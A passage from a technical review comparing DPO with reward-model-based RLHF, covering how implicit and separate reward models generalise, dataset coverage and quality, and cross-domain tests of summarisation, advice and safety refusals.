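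But reward models and policies are usually networks of about the same size, so there are as many possible reward models as policies, and classical learning theory would predict that both need the same amount of data. Supporters of this view reply that networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions when simple ones fit, however large the network. Researchers have often observed this tendency but don't agree on its cause, so the argument relies on an observed pattern.

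There is some direct evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Swamy and colleagues had policies write up to 25 summaries of a post and kept the one a reward model scored highest. For a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, a reward model with 1.4 billion chose almost as well as one with 6.9 billion. For a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, the larger reward model chose no better than the small one. But using a larger policy did improve the summaries.

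### What happens when judging is as hard as writing

If this explanation is correct, the second stage shouldn't help on tasks where judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues made two such tasks. In one, the models wrote two-word summaries. A response that short needs almost no planning, and for a single-token response $Q$ and $r$ are the same. DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and adding online DPO raised it only to 23.2%. On ordinary summaries, the same step had added nearly 10 points for a model of the same size.

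Judging was harder in the other task, which used ROUGE-L. This metric scores a summary by how many of its words appear, in the same order, in a human-written reference summary, and the models couldn't see the references. A perfect judge would have to know every reference, and a model that knew them could write them out itself. DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352. A second pass of plain DPO reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

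Both results came out as predicted, but other explanations could also account for them. DPO's weakness might come from a dataset that covers too little of what a good policy might write. Two-word summaries would reduce that problem too, because there are far fewer of them than long ones. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict how closely a summary matched a text it had no access to. It was probably inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model would not be expected to improve a policy.

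The theory also predicts that the gap between DPO and RLHF should vanish with unlimited comparisons. Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of their dataset and found a roughly constant gap of 10–12 points. They infer that even the full dataset is much too small to close it. This is possible, but if RLHF's advantage is that it needs fewer examples, its lead might be expected to be larger when examples are scarce. They reply that the reward model may become more complicated as the data grows while staying simpler than the matching policy, an explanation that makes the theory harder to refute.

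### How the two rewards rank unfamiliar responses

All of those tests used Reddit posts. Lin and colleagues used six preference datasets, covering chat, instruction following, summaries and answers to questions, to compare how well a separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward rank other models' responses. They trained both on one dataset at a time, then measured how often each scored the preferred response higher in held-out pairs from that dataset and in pairs from the other five. They did this with three training datasets and three instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B), running each combination three times.

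On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the separate reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in only 52% of the runs. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The difference was small, though, as the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

Lin and colleagues also tested prompt shift and response shift separately with Gemma-2B, and the implicit reward was less accurate than the separate reward model under both. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The same labellers had judged both sets, so a change in labellers' taste can't have affected the prompt-shift result.

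One objection is that the two didn't receive the same training. The reward models made one pass over the data and DPO made two, which could make the implicit reward fit the training pairs too closely. But DPO's learning rate was also five times lower, and the team had searched for good settings using UltraFeedback. Swamy and colleagues trained both for a single pass and still found that the separate reward model did better, both on held-out comparisons and at choosing the best of up to 25 new summaries. However, their learning rate for DPO was ten times lower than for the reward model. They chose it because it gave the best policies, but it may have left the implicit reward undertrained for judging summaries. The unequal number of passes is unlikely to fully explain the reward model's advantage, but the different learning rates complicate both comparisons.

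### How wording misleads the implicit reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each reward uses the words of a response. When a network reads a prompt and a response, it computes a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that largely reflects what the text means. A separate reward model multiplies these numbers by a list of weights and adds up the results. Suppose that training changes only the weights. After one small step on a pair with representations $h_w$ (chosen) and $h_l$ (rejected), the reward of any other response with representation $h$ changes by

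$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h,\; h_w - h_l \big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is a positive number that is larger the worse the model currently orders the pair, and the angle brackets are a measure of how well two representations line up. If a response means much the same as the chosen one, its representation is similar and its reward rises, even if the two share no words.

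The implicit reward comes from the probabilities of individual tokens, so the matching formula also depends on which tokens the two responses share. Shared tokens help what the model learned from one response apply to the other. Different tokens that could fill the same position may do the opposite, because the probabilities of all possible tokens at a position add up to one. If training makes "agree" more likely at one position, a synonym such as "concur" can become less likely there. Training against a rejected answer can likewise make synonyms of its words more likely. As a result, the implicit reward may fall for a reworded good answer and rise for a reworded bad one.

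The effect is easiest to prove when every response is a single token. The normalising term cancels between the two responses, so DPO changes only the output weights of the tokens in its training pairs. The implicit rewards of any two tokens outside those pairs always change by the same amount, so DPO can't rank them, and its accuracy stays at 50% however long training lasts. A separate reward model can still rank the two tokens if their representations reflect what they mean. The proof assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed during training, which isn't true in practice, but Razin and colleagues trained all the weights in their experiments and found the same weakness.

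In the simplest experiment, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The team wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as chosen, and four that disagreed, which they marked as rejected. They trained four small language models in two ways, as separate reward models and directly on the preferences. Both the separate reward models and the implicit rewards of the directly trained models ranked the original responses perfectly, even on new prompts. When the team paraphrased the responses, the separate reward models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards ranked the chosen response higher only about 2% of the time. That is much worse than guessing, so training had caused the implicit rewards to rank the paraphrases in reverse.

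In this experiment the harm came from new wording, not from new prompts by themselves. Razin and colleagues also cite a proof by Im and Li that an implicit reward can generalise well to unseen prompts if the possible responses stay the same. Responses rarely stay the same outside such experiments, since a summary of a different article, for example, needs different words.

A larger experiment trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, in some runs on UltraFeedback and in others on RewardMATH, a dataset of solutions to maths problems. The table gives the average accuracy of each kind of reward.

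| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
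| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The separate reward model did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. After training on maths, the implicit reward's accuracy fell almost to chance on maths solutions from another source. But when the subject changed from general chat to maths and code, the implicit reward was almost 10 points ahead. When it changed from maths to chat and code, neither kind of reward did much better than guessing. Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit reward sometimes does better in a new domain.

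This evidence is the hardest to reconcile with the view that separate reward models generalise further, and it seems to contradict Lin and colleagues. But the two papers tested different kinds of change. Most of Lin and colleagues' unfamiliar datasets still compared answers to general requests or summaries, while preferences in maths and code pairs often depend on whether an answer is correct. The results also differ on familiar data, where Lin and colleagues found almost no difference and Razin and colleagues found one of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback. Details such as the starting model and the training settings therefore seem to matter a good deal. Together, the results support the narrower claim that a separate reward model generalises better to new wording and related tasks, but not reliably to a new subject.

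### Ranking answers without being able to write them

The experiments on wording are also relevant to the argument that judging responses is simpler than writing good ones. Some researchers had suggested that the implicit reward ranks badly because DPO has to learn to do both. Razin and colleagues tested this with a problem where checking an answer is easy but no fast general method for finding one is known. Each prompt described a network of points and lines, and the task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route along the lines that visits every point once and returns to the start.

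Researchers trained Pythia 1B on pairs of routes, one valid and one not. On unseen networks, the implicit reward identified the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward model. Yet the policy that defines this implicit reward wrote no valid routes, even for networks in the training set.

This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed since the start of training, and a response can become many times more likely while remaining very unlikely. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward can put every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if the total probability of the correct responses grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a margin of 0.7, that factor is about 1,100. A policy that started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing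 a correct answer could then rank answers perfectly and still have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct one.

The need to learn to write answers therefore doesn't explain why the implicit reward ranks them badly. This counts against part of Swamy and colleagues' case, because they had used their theory to explain the poor ranking too. Razin and colleagues accept that DPO may still produce worse policies than RLHF because writing answers is harder to learn than ranking them. They suggest that reliance on wording could be another cause, but their experiments measured rankings, not the answers that trained policies write.

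### Whether better ranking leads to better answers

The same experiment shows, in an extreme form, that ranking accuracy is only indirect evidence of how well a policy writes. Developers who use plain DPO never rank responses with the implicit reward. The accuracy results matter most when developers use a reward to choose or label new responses, as in RLHF and in DPO run in rounds.

Lin and colleagues tested the second of these uses. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds on new prompts. In one version a separate reward model labelled the policy's new responses, and in the other the policy's own implicit reward did. They evaluated both on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length.

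| Win rate against GPT-4 | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| After DPO | 10.09% | 10.09% |
| After one more round | 13.56% | 11.02% |
| After two more rounds | 13.86% | 11.13% |

This partly answers Rafailov and colleagues' question about self-labelling. The policy that labelled its own responses gained only about 1 point over plain DPO, while the same procedure with a separate reward model gained nearly 4. However, the result comes from one small model, and it isn't evidence about an unfamiliar domain because AlpacaEval tests general instruction following.

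A few points of ranking accuracy may matter. Guessing scores 50%, and disagreement among labellers keeps the best achievable score well below 100%, so a 3-point difference is a larger share of the achievable range than it seems. Training also uses the reward repeatedly, and each round starts from a policy already affected by earlier mistakes. As Swamy and colleagues increased the number of candidate summaries per post, up to 25, the rewards that fitted held-out comparisons better also selected better summaries.

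Separate reward models may also have an advantage besides accuracy. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, they consistently scored two responses further apart than the implicit reward did, after adjustment for differences in scale. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the average gap was 1.01, against 0.81 for the implicit reward. Some of the same researchers had earlier proved that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives a policy's responses nearly equal scores. One reward model can therefore be better for training a policy than another that ranks responses just as accurately. The wider gaps can't explain Swamy and colleagues' summarisation results, because online DPO uses only the order of the scores.

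## The view that the data matters more than the choice of method

The arguments for DPO and for a separate reward model both compare methods on the same dataset. Some researchers think the dataset deserves more attention. They think a policy generalises well if its preference dataset has varied prompts, good responses and reliable labels, and badly without them, whichever method trained it. They accept that the choice of method affects generalisation, but think the choice of dataset affects it more. Karouzos and colleagues' tests on new domains lend this view some support, since how they adapted a model to the domain mattered more than the training objective.

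### What the dataset has to cover

Part of the case is theoretical and concerns coverage. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of the training prompts and $\mu$ the distribution that the dataset's responses came from. The dataset covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

$$\max_{x,\,y:\ \rho(x)>0}\ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

If the source of the data gives some response once in a million tries and the policy gives it half the time, $C$ is at least 500,000. A small $C$ means the dataset is likely to contain the kinds of response the policy would write.

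Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, distinguish two versions of this condition. Global coverage requires one $C$ that works for every possible policy, including a policy that always gives the same rare response. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. They assume that the reference model wrote the dataset's responses, and prove that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a fixed multiple of

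$$C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for RLHF}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses like those in the dataset. The local constant is never larger than the global one and can be far smaller. The global constant has to be at least 1 divided by the probability of the least likely response. A single response with a log-probability of −50 already pushes it to about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so for real language models the guarantee for DPO is worth very little.

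They also prove that DPO can fail completely without global coverage. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the reference model only generates the first two. With $\beta$ at 0.1, suppose DPO's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both. Each then gets only $e^{-0.1}$, or 90%, of the probability it should have, and the remaining 10% goes to the third response, which may be terrible. DPO's loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the first two. RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so it would penalise the third response as soon as the policy generated it.

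The proof shows that such a policy can fit the data, but not that training will find it. The guarantee for RLHF also assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded. Song and colleagues accept that an unbounded score for the third response would make RLHF fail too, but point out that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. Even the local constant can be very large.

If DPO's problem is the missing KL penalty, adding one should help. Song and colleagues added a penalty computed on responses that the policy writes during training, which requires no labels or reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. Both policies also stayed closer to the reference model. The results were still below published ones for PPO, so the penalty probably isn't PPO's only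 advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may also generalise better.

### From covered responses to new prompts

Coverage in this sense is mainly about responses. The condition applies only to prompts that the training distribution can produce, those with $\rho(x) > 0$, and the guarantees average over the same prompts. Like the equivalence proofs, the guarantees therefore do not establish what happens on other kinds of prompt. What the model learns carries over to a new prompt only through features that the network also uses for the training prompts.

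Song and colleagues show this kind of sharing in a simulation, though with unseen responses instead of unseen prompts. They described each of 100 responses by 16 numbers and made the true reward a weighted sum of those numbers. The 10,000 comparisons involved only the first 50 responses, and the best response was not among them. DPO and RLHF both made the best response more likely, because the 50 responses were varied enough to determine all 16 weights. In a second simulation, the responses had no features in common, so comparisons among half of them contained no information about the other half. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen half, which included some very bad responses.

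The same reasoning should apply to prompts. If a network represents Reddit posts and news articles in similar ways, and the same features make a summary of either one good, then comparisons between summaries of one are informative about the other. Varied prompts make such overlap more likely, which is a reason to collect them. But nobody knows in advance which features a large network will share across different kinds of prompts, so this reasoning can't predict which new prompts a policy will handle well.

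### Fourteen datasets and two algorithms

The main experimental evidence comes from *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, in which Ivison and colleagues changed one part of preference training at a time. They started from Tulu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and scored each trained model on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Most benchmark prompts differ from those in the preference datasets, so the average score is a rough measure of performance on unseen prompts. However, the team didn't sort the benchmarks by how much they differ from the training data.

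The starting model averaged 56.8. After DPO on each of 14 datasets separately (two of them versions of UltraFeedback), the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Larger datasets weren't reliably better. UltraFeedback, with 60,908 pairs, gave the best result, while 500,000 pairs based on votes in online forums gave only 56.9. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, did about as well as HH-RLHF, with 158,530. The best datasets improved truthfulness and instruction following by more than 8 points, but none improved factual knowledge by as much as 1 point.

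The team then trained the same model with both DPO and PPO on five of the datasets, using the same labelled pairs for each method and at most 60,908 pairs per dataset.

| Average over six categories | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. But the best and worst datasets were 6.3 points apart with either method, while the two methods never differed by more than 1.2 points on the same dataset.

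Better reward models had little effect on PPO's average score. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on school maths problems rose from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on a mixture of about 260,000 comparisons raised its score on a benchmark for ranking responses from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it averaged 61.6, below the earlier 62.2. This result counts against the expectation that a more accurate reward model produces a better policy.

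Extra unlabelled prompts didn't improve general performance either. When the team added maths and coding prompts to the reinforcement learning stage, the average score with the larger reward model fell from 62.8 to 62.4. Prompts mattered more for maths alone, where PPO on prompts from the benchmark's own training set, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, raised accuracy from 46% before preference training to 62%. But with the smaller reward model trained on UltraFeedback, maths prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own prompts. Ivison and colleagues suspect that this reward model generalised poorly to prompts it hadn't seen. If so, RLHF can benefit from new kinds of unlabelled prompts only when its reward model already scores responses to them accurately.

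"Unpacking DPO and PPO" concludes that data quality matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the extra prompts. Ranking the extra prompts last is less certain, because they changed the score more than the choice of algorithm did in a smaller test with Llama 3 8B. In that test, DPO reached 64.1 and PPO 65.8, but adding the extra prompts cut PPO's score to 58.9.

### What makes a preference dataset good

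Researchers who stress the data disagree about which of its properties matter. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, think it is mainly the quality of the chosen responses. Write $\pi_w$ for the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ for that of rejected ones. If the two are independent, the policy that minimises DPO's loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

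When $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses are drawn from the reference model, the policy simply imitates the chosen responses. In experiments, better chosen responses consistently produced a better policy, while changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference.

But Ivison and colleagues found that the strength of the models that wrote the responses had almost no effect. They made three subsets of UltraFeedback with 10,000 prompts each, using responses from only strong, middling or weak models. DPO training on these subsets gave average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. They infer that GPT-4's judgement of which response was better mattered more than how good the responses were.

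When $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent in the formula is 10, so a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by about 1,000. This is a risk because the weight grows whatever made the response more common, including a habit of the model that wrote it.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied this risk in a cheap recipe for preference data. A large model writes every chosen response and a smaller one from the same family writes every rejected one, so nobody has to judge them. If the large model uses bullet points in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the small one in a share $p_r$, then guessing the label from bullet points alone is right with probability

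$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

For shares of 80% and 30%, that is 75%, and adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce it. The large model may also use more bullet points than the other model in maths and fewer in chat. The bias then disappears from the overall average, but a policy can still learn it for each kind of prompt. If the pairs come from many models, and each model's responses are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, such habits largely cancel out.

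To test the recipe, Curci and colleagues took a dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, in which several models had written the responses and a language model had judged them. They kept the prompts and replaced the responses. DPO on the original data raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points. On the new versions, averaged over different pairs of models, it lowered the average by 0.1 points. The starting model and the algorithm were the same, so the difference came from the responses and labels. The test doesn't separate the effects of these two, because the new versions changed the responses and also removed the judge. But using more models as writers, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models they tested.

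The best data may also depend on the model and its stage of training. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data* (2025) estimated how individual training pairs affect performance on validation data, and found that some pairs help one model and harm another. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* found that, for Zephyr, varied responses worked better early in preference training and high-quality ones worked better later.

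### A curated mixture

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public datasets by training eight models on each, using DPO with the same settings. One of the datasets is called ORPO, which is also the name of a training method. They then built a mixture of all five, UltraMix, and tested it the same way. The table shows averages over 14 benchmarks for two of the models.

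| Preference dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 |

UltraMix was best for all eight models, although it has about 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. To build it, the team used a language model to rate the prompts and a reward model to score the responses. In four of the five datasets, the reward model's scores matched the label for only 70–80% of the pairs. The team removed the mismatched pairs, along with poor prompts, low-scoring chosen responses and duplicates, which left 170,000 pairs.

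That first version did worse than TuluDPO on coding and instruction following, so the team added 17,000 maths and coding pairs and then 3,000 requests for information and reasoning tasks. In the final mixture, 39% of the pairs are requests for information, 20% are maths, 13% are coding and 9% are reasoning.

The gains are large for a change of data alone, but they may overstate how well UltraMix would work on new prompts. The team adjusted the mixture after seeing which benchmarks it did poorly on, then reported scores on the same benchmarks. The recipe also worked on six more models, but those tests don't show whether it works on other tasks. Djuhera and colleagues used DPO throughout this comparison, so it can't show whether the data matters more than the method.

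### How far the ranking holds

Whether data or method matters more depends on the options compared. Ivison and colleagues chose datasets that varied widely, from forum votes to GPT-4's scores, but compared only two algorithms, both carefully tuned. Much of the spread between datasets came from two collections of votes by Chatbot Arena's users, which made the model much less safe. Without those two, the spread shrinks from 9.5 points to 4.8. The remaining choices make less difference to a developer who has already settled on UltraFeedback. Averaging its separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, instead of using its overall score, gained 0.7 points with DPO. Switching from DPO to PPO then gained another 1.2 points.

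The differences between methods are also larger in individual categories than in the averages. On Nectar, PPO was 6.6 points better than DPO at coding and 8 points worse at truthfulness. Across the five datasets, DPO's coding score ranged from 39.0 to 45.9, and PPO's only from 45.6 to 47.7, so much of the apparent effect of the data on coding was specific to DPO. Similarly, on the 2023 Chatbot Arena data, DPO lost 24.5 points on safety and PPO lost 12.4. For truthfulness, however, PPO's scores varied more than DPO's.

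Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, tested how sensitive DPO and RLHF are to poor data. They used a policy with 160 million parameters, a reward model with 70 million and a larger gold reward model to stand in for people. In the high-quality dataset, the chosen response was the best of 16 that the starting model had written. In the mixed dataset, half of the chosen responses were only the better of two. Over five runs, DPO did worse on the mixed data than on the high-quality data, while RLHF did about equally well on both.

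One likely reason is that DPO makes a mediocre chosen response more probable just because the other response was worse. A reward model can learn from the same pair which response is better, and the policy can then write something better than either. This fits Song and colleagues' result that RLHF needs less coverage. Ivison and colleagues also cite work by Xu and others in which DPO did poorly on data unlike the starting model's own responses. But although RLHF was less sensitive to the data in Morimura and colleagues' test, its overall score was only comparable to DPO's. The team also used tiny models and chose the training settings to suit DPO.

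Filtered DPO removes preference pairs during training. Before each pass, the policy writes a response to every prompt, and a reward model trained on the same dataset compares it with the dataset's chosen response. If the policy's response scores higher, the method drops the pair as no longer useful. With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, filtered DPO on data of mixed quality matched plain DPO on high-quality data. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on Anthropic's helpfulness data, filtering raised the win rate against the starting model from 54% to 63%.

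Filtered DPO and UltraMix both use a reward model to improve the data. Their gains support the view that data quality matters, but they also weaken the contrast between better data and a better method, because the data improved partly through the use of a reward model, which DPO was meant to make unnecessary.

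## Tests of trained policies on prompts from a new domain

The most direct way to test the three views, such as Zeng and colleagues' expectation that DPO generalises poorly when its dataset covers too little, is to train policies with both methods on one domain and judge what they write in another. Rafailov and colleagues ran such a test in 2023 with a single model, and DPO did better than PPO on news articles. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with two newer models, more methods and two further changes of domain.

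### Three changes of domain

The team started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, so that it could isolate the effect of each later training stage. It compared three direct methods (DPO, KTO and ORPO) with two forms of RLHF (PPO and GRPO) and with supervised fine-tuning alone. Each experiment had a training domain with preference labels and a new domain without them:

- Summaries: from Reddit posts, with about 92,000 labelled pairs, to CNN and Daily Mail articles.
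- Advice: from questions on AskEngineers to questions on AskCulinary, both of them Reddit forums.
- Safety: from harmful requests about cybercrime, with about 12,300 pairs, to requests about violence and physical harm.

GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a human-written one, and each piece of advice with the reply that people had preferred. The safety score is the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation system didn't flag.

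In the simplest setting, fine-tuning and preference training both used only data from the training domain. Other settings added examples from the new domain to the fine-tuning data but still took all preference pairs from the training domain.

### Large gaps and low scores

The best-known result concerns Llama's summaries after training on Reddit posts alone.

| Win rate against human-written summaries | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
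|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 |
| ORPO | 60.96% | 35.30% | 25.66 |
| KTO | 81.06% | 51.10% | 29.96 |
| DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 |
| GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% | 3.79 |
| PPO | 44.30% | 59.69% | −15.39 |

On news articles, DPO, GRPO and PPO score within 1.6 points of one another, and with 1,000 test articles each score has a standard error of about that size. DPO's gap between Reddit posts and news articles is more than eight times GRPO's because DPO scored 27 points higher than GRPO on Reddit posts. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that direct methods specialise too much in the training domain and are brittle outside it. But a developer who needed summaries of both Reddit posts and news would still choose DPO, and one who needed only news summaries would have little reason to prefer any of the three.

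PPO's negative gap is even weaker evidence in its favour, because any method can shrink its gap by getting worse at the task it was trained on. PPO started from the fine-tuned model, which won on 59.57% of Reddit posts, and lowered that win rate to 44.30%. The team attributes this partly to PPO's instability and to forgetting. ORPO's gap is smaller than DPO's, but its win rate on news summaries was 23 points lower.

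The fine-tuned model is also the baseline that the 2023 test lacked. Compared with it, DPO raised the win rate on news by 22 points, GRPO by 23 and PPO by 24. Training on comparisons of Reddit summaries therefore improved news summaries under all three methods. ORPO brought no gain on news, so the direct methods differ considerably.

The claim that DPO specialised to Reddit still has some support. DPO gained 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, while GRPO gained only 3 on Reddit and 23 on news. Part of what DPO learned evidently helps only on Reddit posts. The team describes this as overfitting, but DPO's score on news also rose. Showing overfitting would require evidence that the news score peaked during training and then fell, and the paper reports only the final policies.

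Karouzos and colleagues give different learning rates for DPO in the two versions of their paper. The January version gives $10^{-6}$. The latest version gives $10^{-5}$, ten times the rate for PPO and GRPO, but the scores for Llama's summaries are the same in both. If the later figure is correct, DPO might have specialised less with a lower learning rate.

### The second model

OLMo's results don't fit the account that direct methods are brittle. After training on Reddit posts alone, DPO had a gap of −1 point, compared with 6.5 for PPO and 8.3 for GRPO. DPO therefore generalised best by the same measure that counted against it on Llama, but this was because it had learned almost nothing. Its win rate on Reddit posts was 40.7%, slightly below the 43.1% from fine-tuning alone. ORPO, the weakest method on Llama, gave OLMo its best score on news in this setting, 54.0%.

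The choice of fine-tuning data changed the order of the methods again. In every row below, the preference pairs came only from Reddit.

| Win rate on news articles | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned on Reddit posts | 58.1% | 58.8% | 59.7% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on news | 56.8% | 63.1% | 60.1% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on both | 68.5% | 60.7% | 58.1% |
| OLMo, fine-tuned on Reddit posts | 41.7% | 42.8% | 41.7% |
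| OLMo, fine-tuned on news | 60.4% | 52.1% | 43.0% |
| OLMo, fine-tuned on both | 66.9% | 55.9% | 42.9% |

When fine-tuning used both kinds of text, DPO produced the best news summaries on both models, by 8 points on Llama and 11 on OLMo. It also had the largest gaps of the three methods, 19 and 21 points, so choosing a method for its smaller gap would have given worse news summaries. GRPO beat DPO most clearly when Llama was fine-tuned on news alone.

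Mixed fine-tuning had already trained OLMo on human-written news summaries, but the preference data included no comparisons of news summaries, only of Reddit summaries. Training on these comparisons with DPO still transferred well to news, raising OLMo's win rate there from 40.4% to 66.9%.

These results support the team's broader conclusion that the choice of adaptation data matters more than the training objective. Fine-tuning before DPO also matters. When the team applied DPO directly to the base Llama model, the win rate on news was 38.3%, 20 points lower than when they first fine-tuned the model on Reddit posts.

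One pair of OLMo results is hard to explain, though. DPO used the same Reddit comparisons in both cases, yet its win rate on Reddit posts was 41% after fine-tuning on Reddit alone and 88% after fine-tuning on Reddit and news articles. Adding news articles shouldn't make that much difference to Reddit summaries. The Reddit-only run may have failed to train properly, but readers can't tell from one score per setting.

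### Cooking questions for a model trained on engineering

For advice, most gaps were within a few points of zero, and none was much larger than 8. Gaps this small could mean either that a method transfers preferences well or that it hardly changes the model, and here there was very little improvement to transfer. The base version of Llama already won on 61.4% of cooking questions, and after fine-tuning and DPO on engineering questions it won on 61.5%. Even on engineering questions, DPO left the fine-tuned model's win rate unchanged at 60.7%.

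The judge may also have missed a real difference. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the model trained on engineering questions explained how fat runs off a bare pan, smokes and can catch fire, while a model whose fine-tuning included cooking questions wrote about stock and gravy. GPT-5-nano often rated both kinds of answer as helpful, so Karouzos and colleagues wrote stricter instructions that called for a professional culinary manner and discouraged engineering jargon.

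Under these instructions, the win rate of the DPO policy trained only on engineering questions fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. The team infers that the first judge's scores understated the loss from changing domain. But models fine-tuned on cooking questions lost almost as much, 3.5 points without preference training and 2.8 with DPO, although they had fewer engineering habits to penalise, if any. The stricter judge may have marked down the casual tone of Reddit answers as well as misplaced engineering, and forum users may not want a professional tone. The team didn't apply this judge to PPO or GRPO, so we can't tell whether RLHF would have kept a better culinary tone.

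### Refusing unfamiliar kinds of harmful request

Safety training transferred poorly from cybercrime to violence. The base Llama model gave unflagged responses to 33% of the violent requests, and fine-tuning on cybercrime data raised this only to about 40%. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime pairs did no better, at 39.5%, but it scored only 43.9% on cybercrime. The policy still gave harmful answers to most cybercrime requests, so it had no strong tendency to refuse that could transfer to violence.

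Some direct methods did teach safer responses, and in those cases much of the improvement carried over to the new domain. OLMo with mixed fine-tuning and DPO scored 83% on cybercrime and 66% on violence, while GRPO after the same fine-tuning scored 45% and 43%. KTO applied to OLMo's base model without fine-tuning scored 75% on cybercrime and 76% on violence. On Llama, KTO scored 70.5% on violence without fine-tuning and 35.5% after fine-tuning on cybercrime, so the result depends heavily on the training recipe. The measure is crude, since a policy that refused every request, harmful or not, would score 100%.

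Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) report much better transfer in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a paper from a student research workshop at the EACL conference. They compare DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and best-of-16 sampling on LLaMA 7B, a model from 2023. In best-of-16 sampling, the fine-tuned model writes 16 responses and a reward model picks one. The preference data combined about 9,700 general examples with 10,800 from PKU-SafeRLHF, which was also the source of the cybercrime pairs. The test used more PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and harmful prompts from two other collections.

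| Share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best of 16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |

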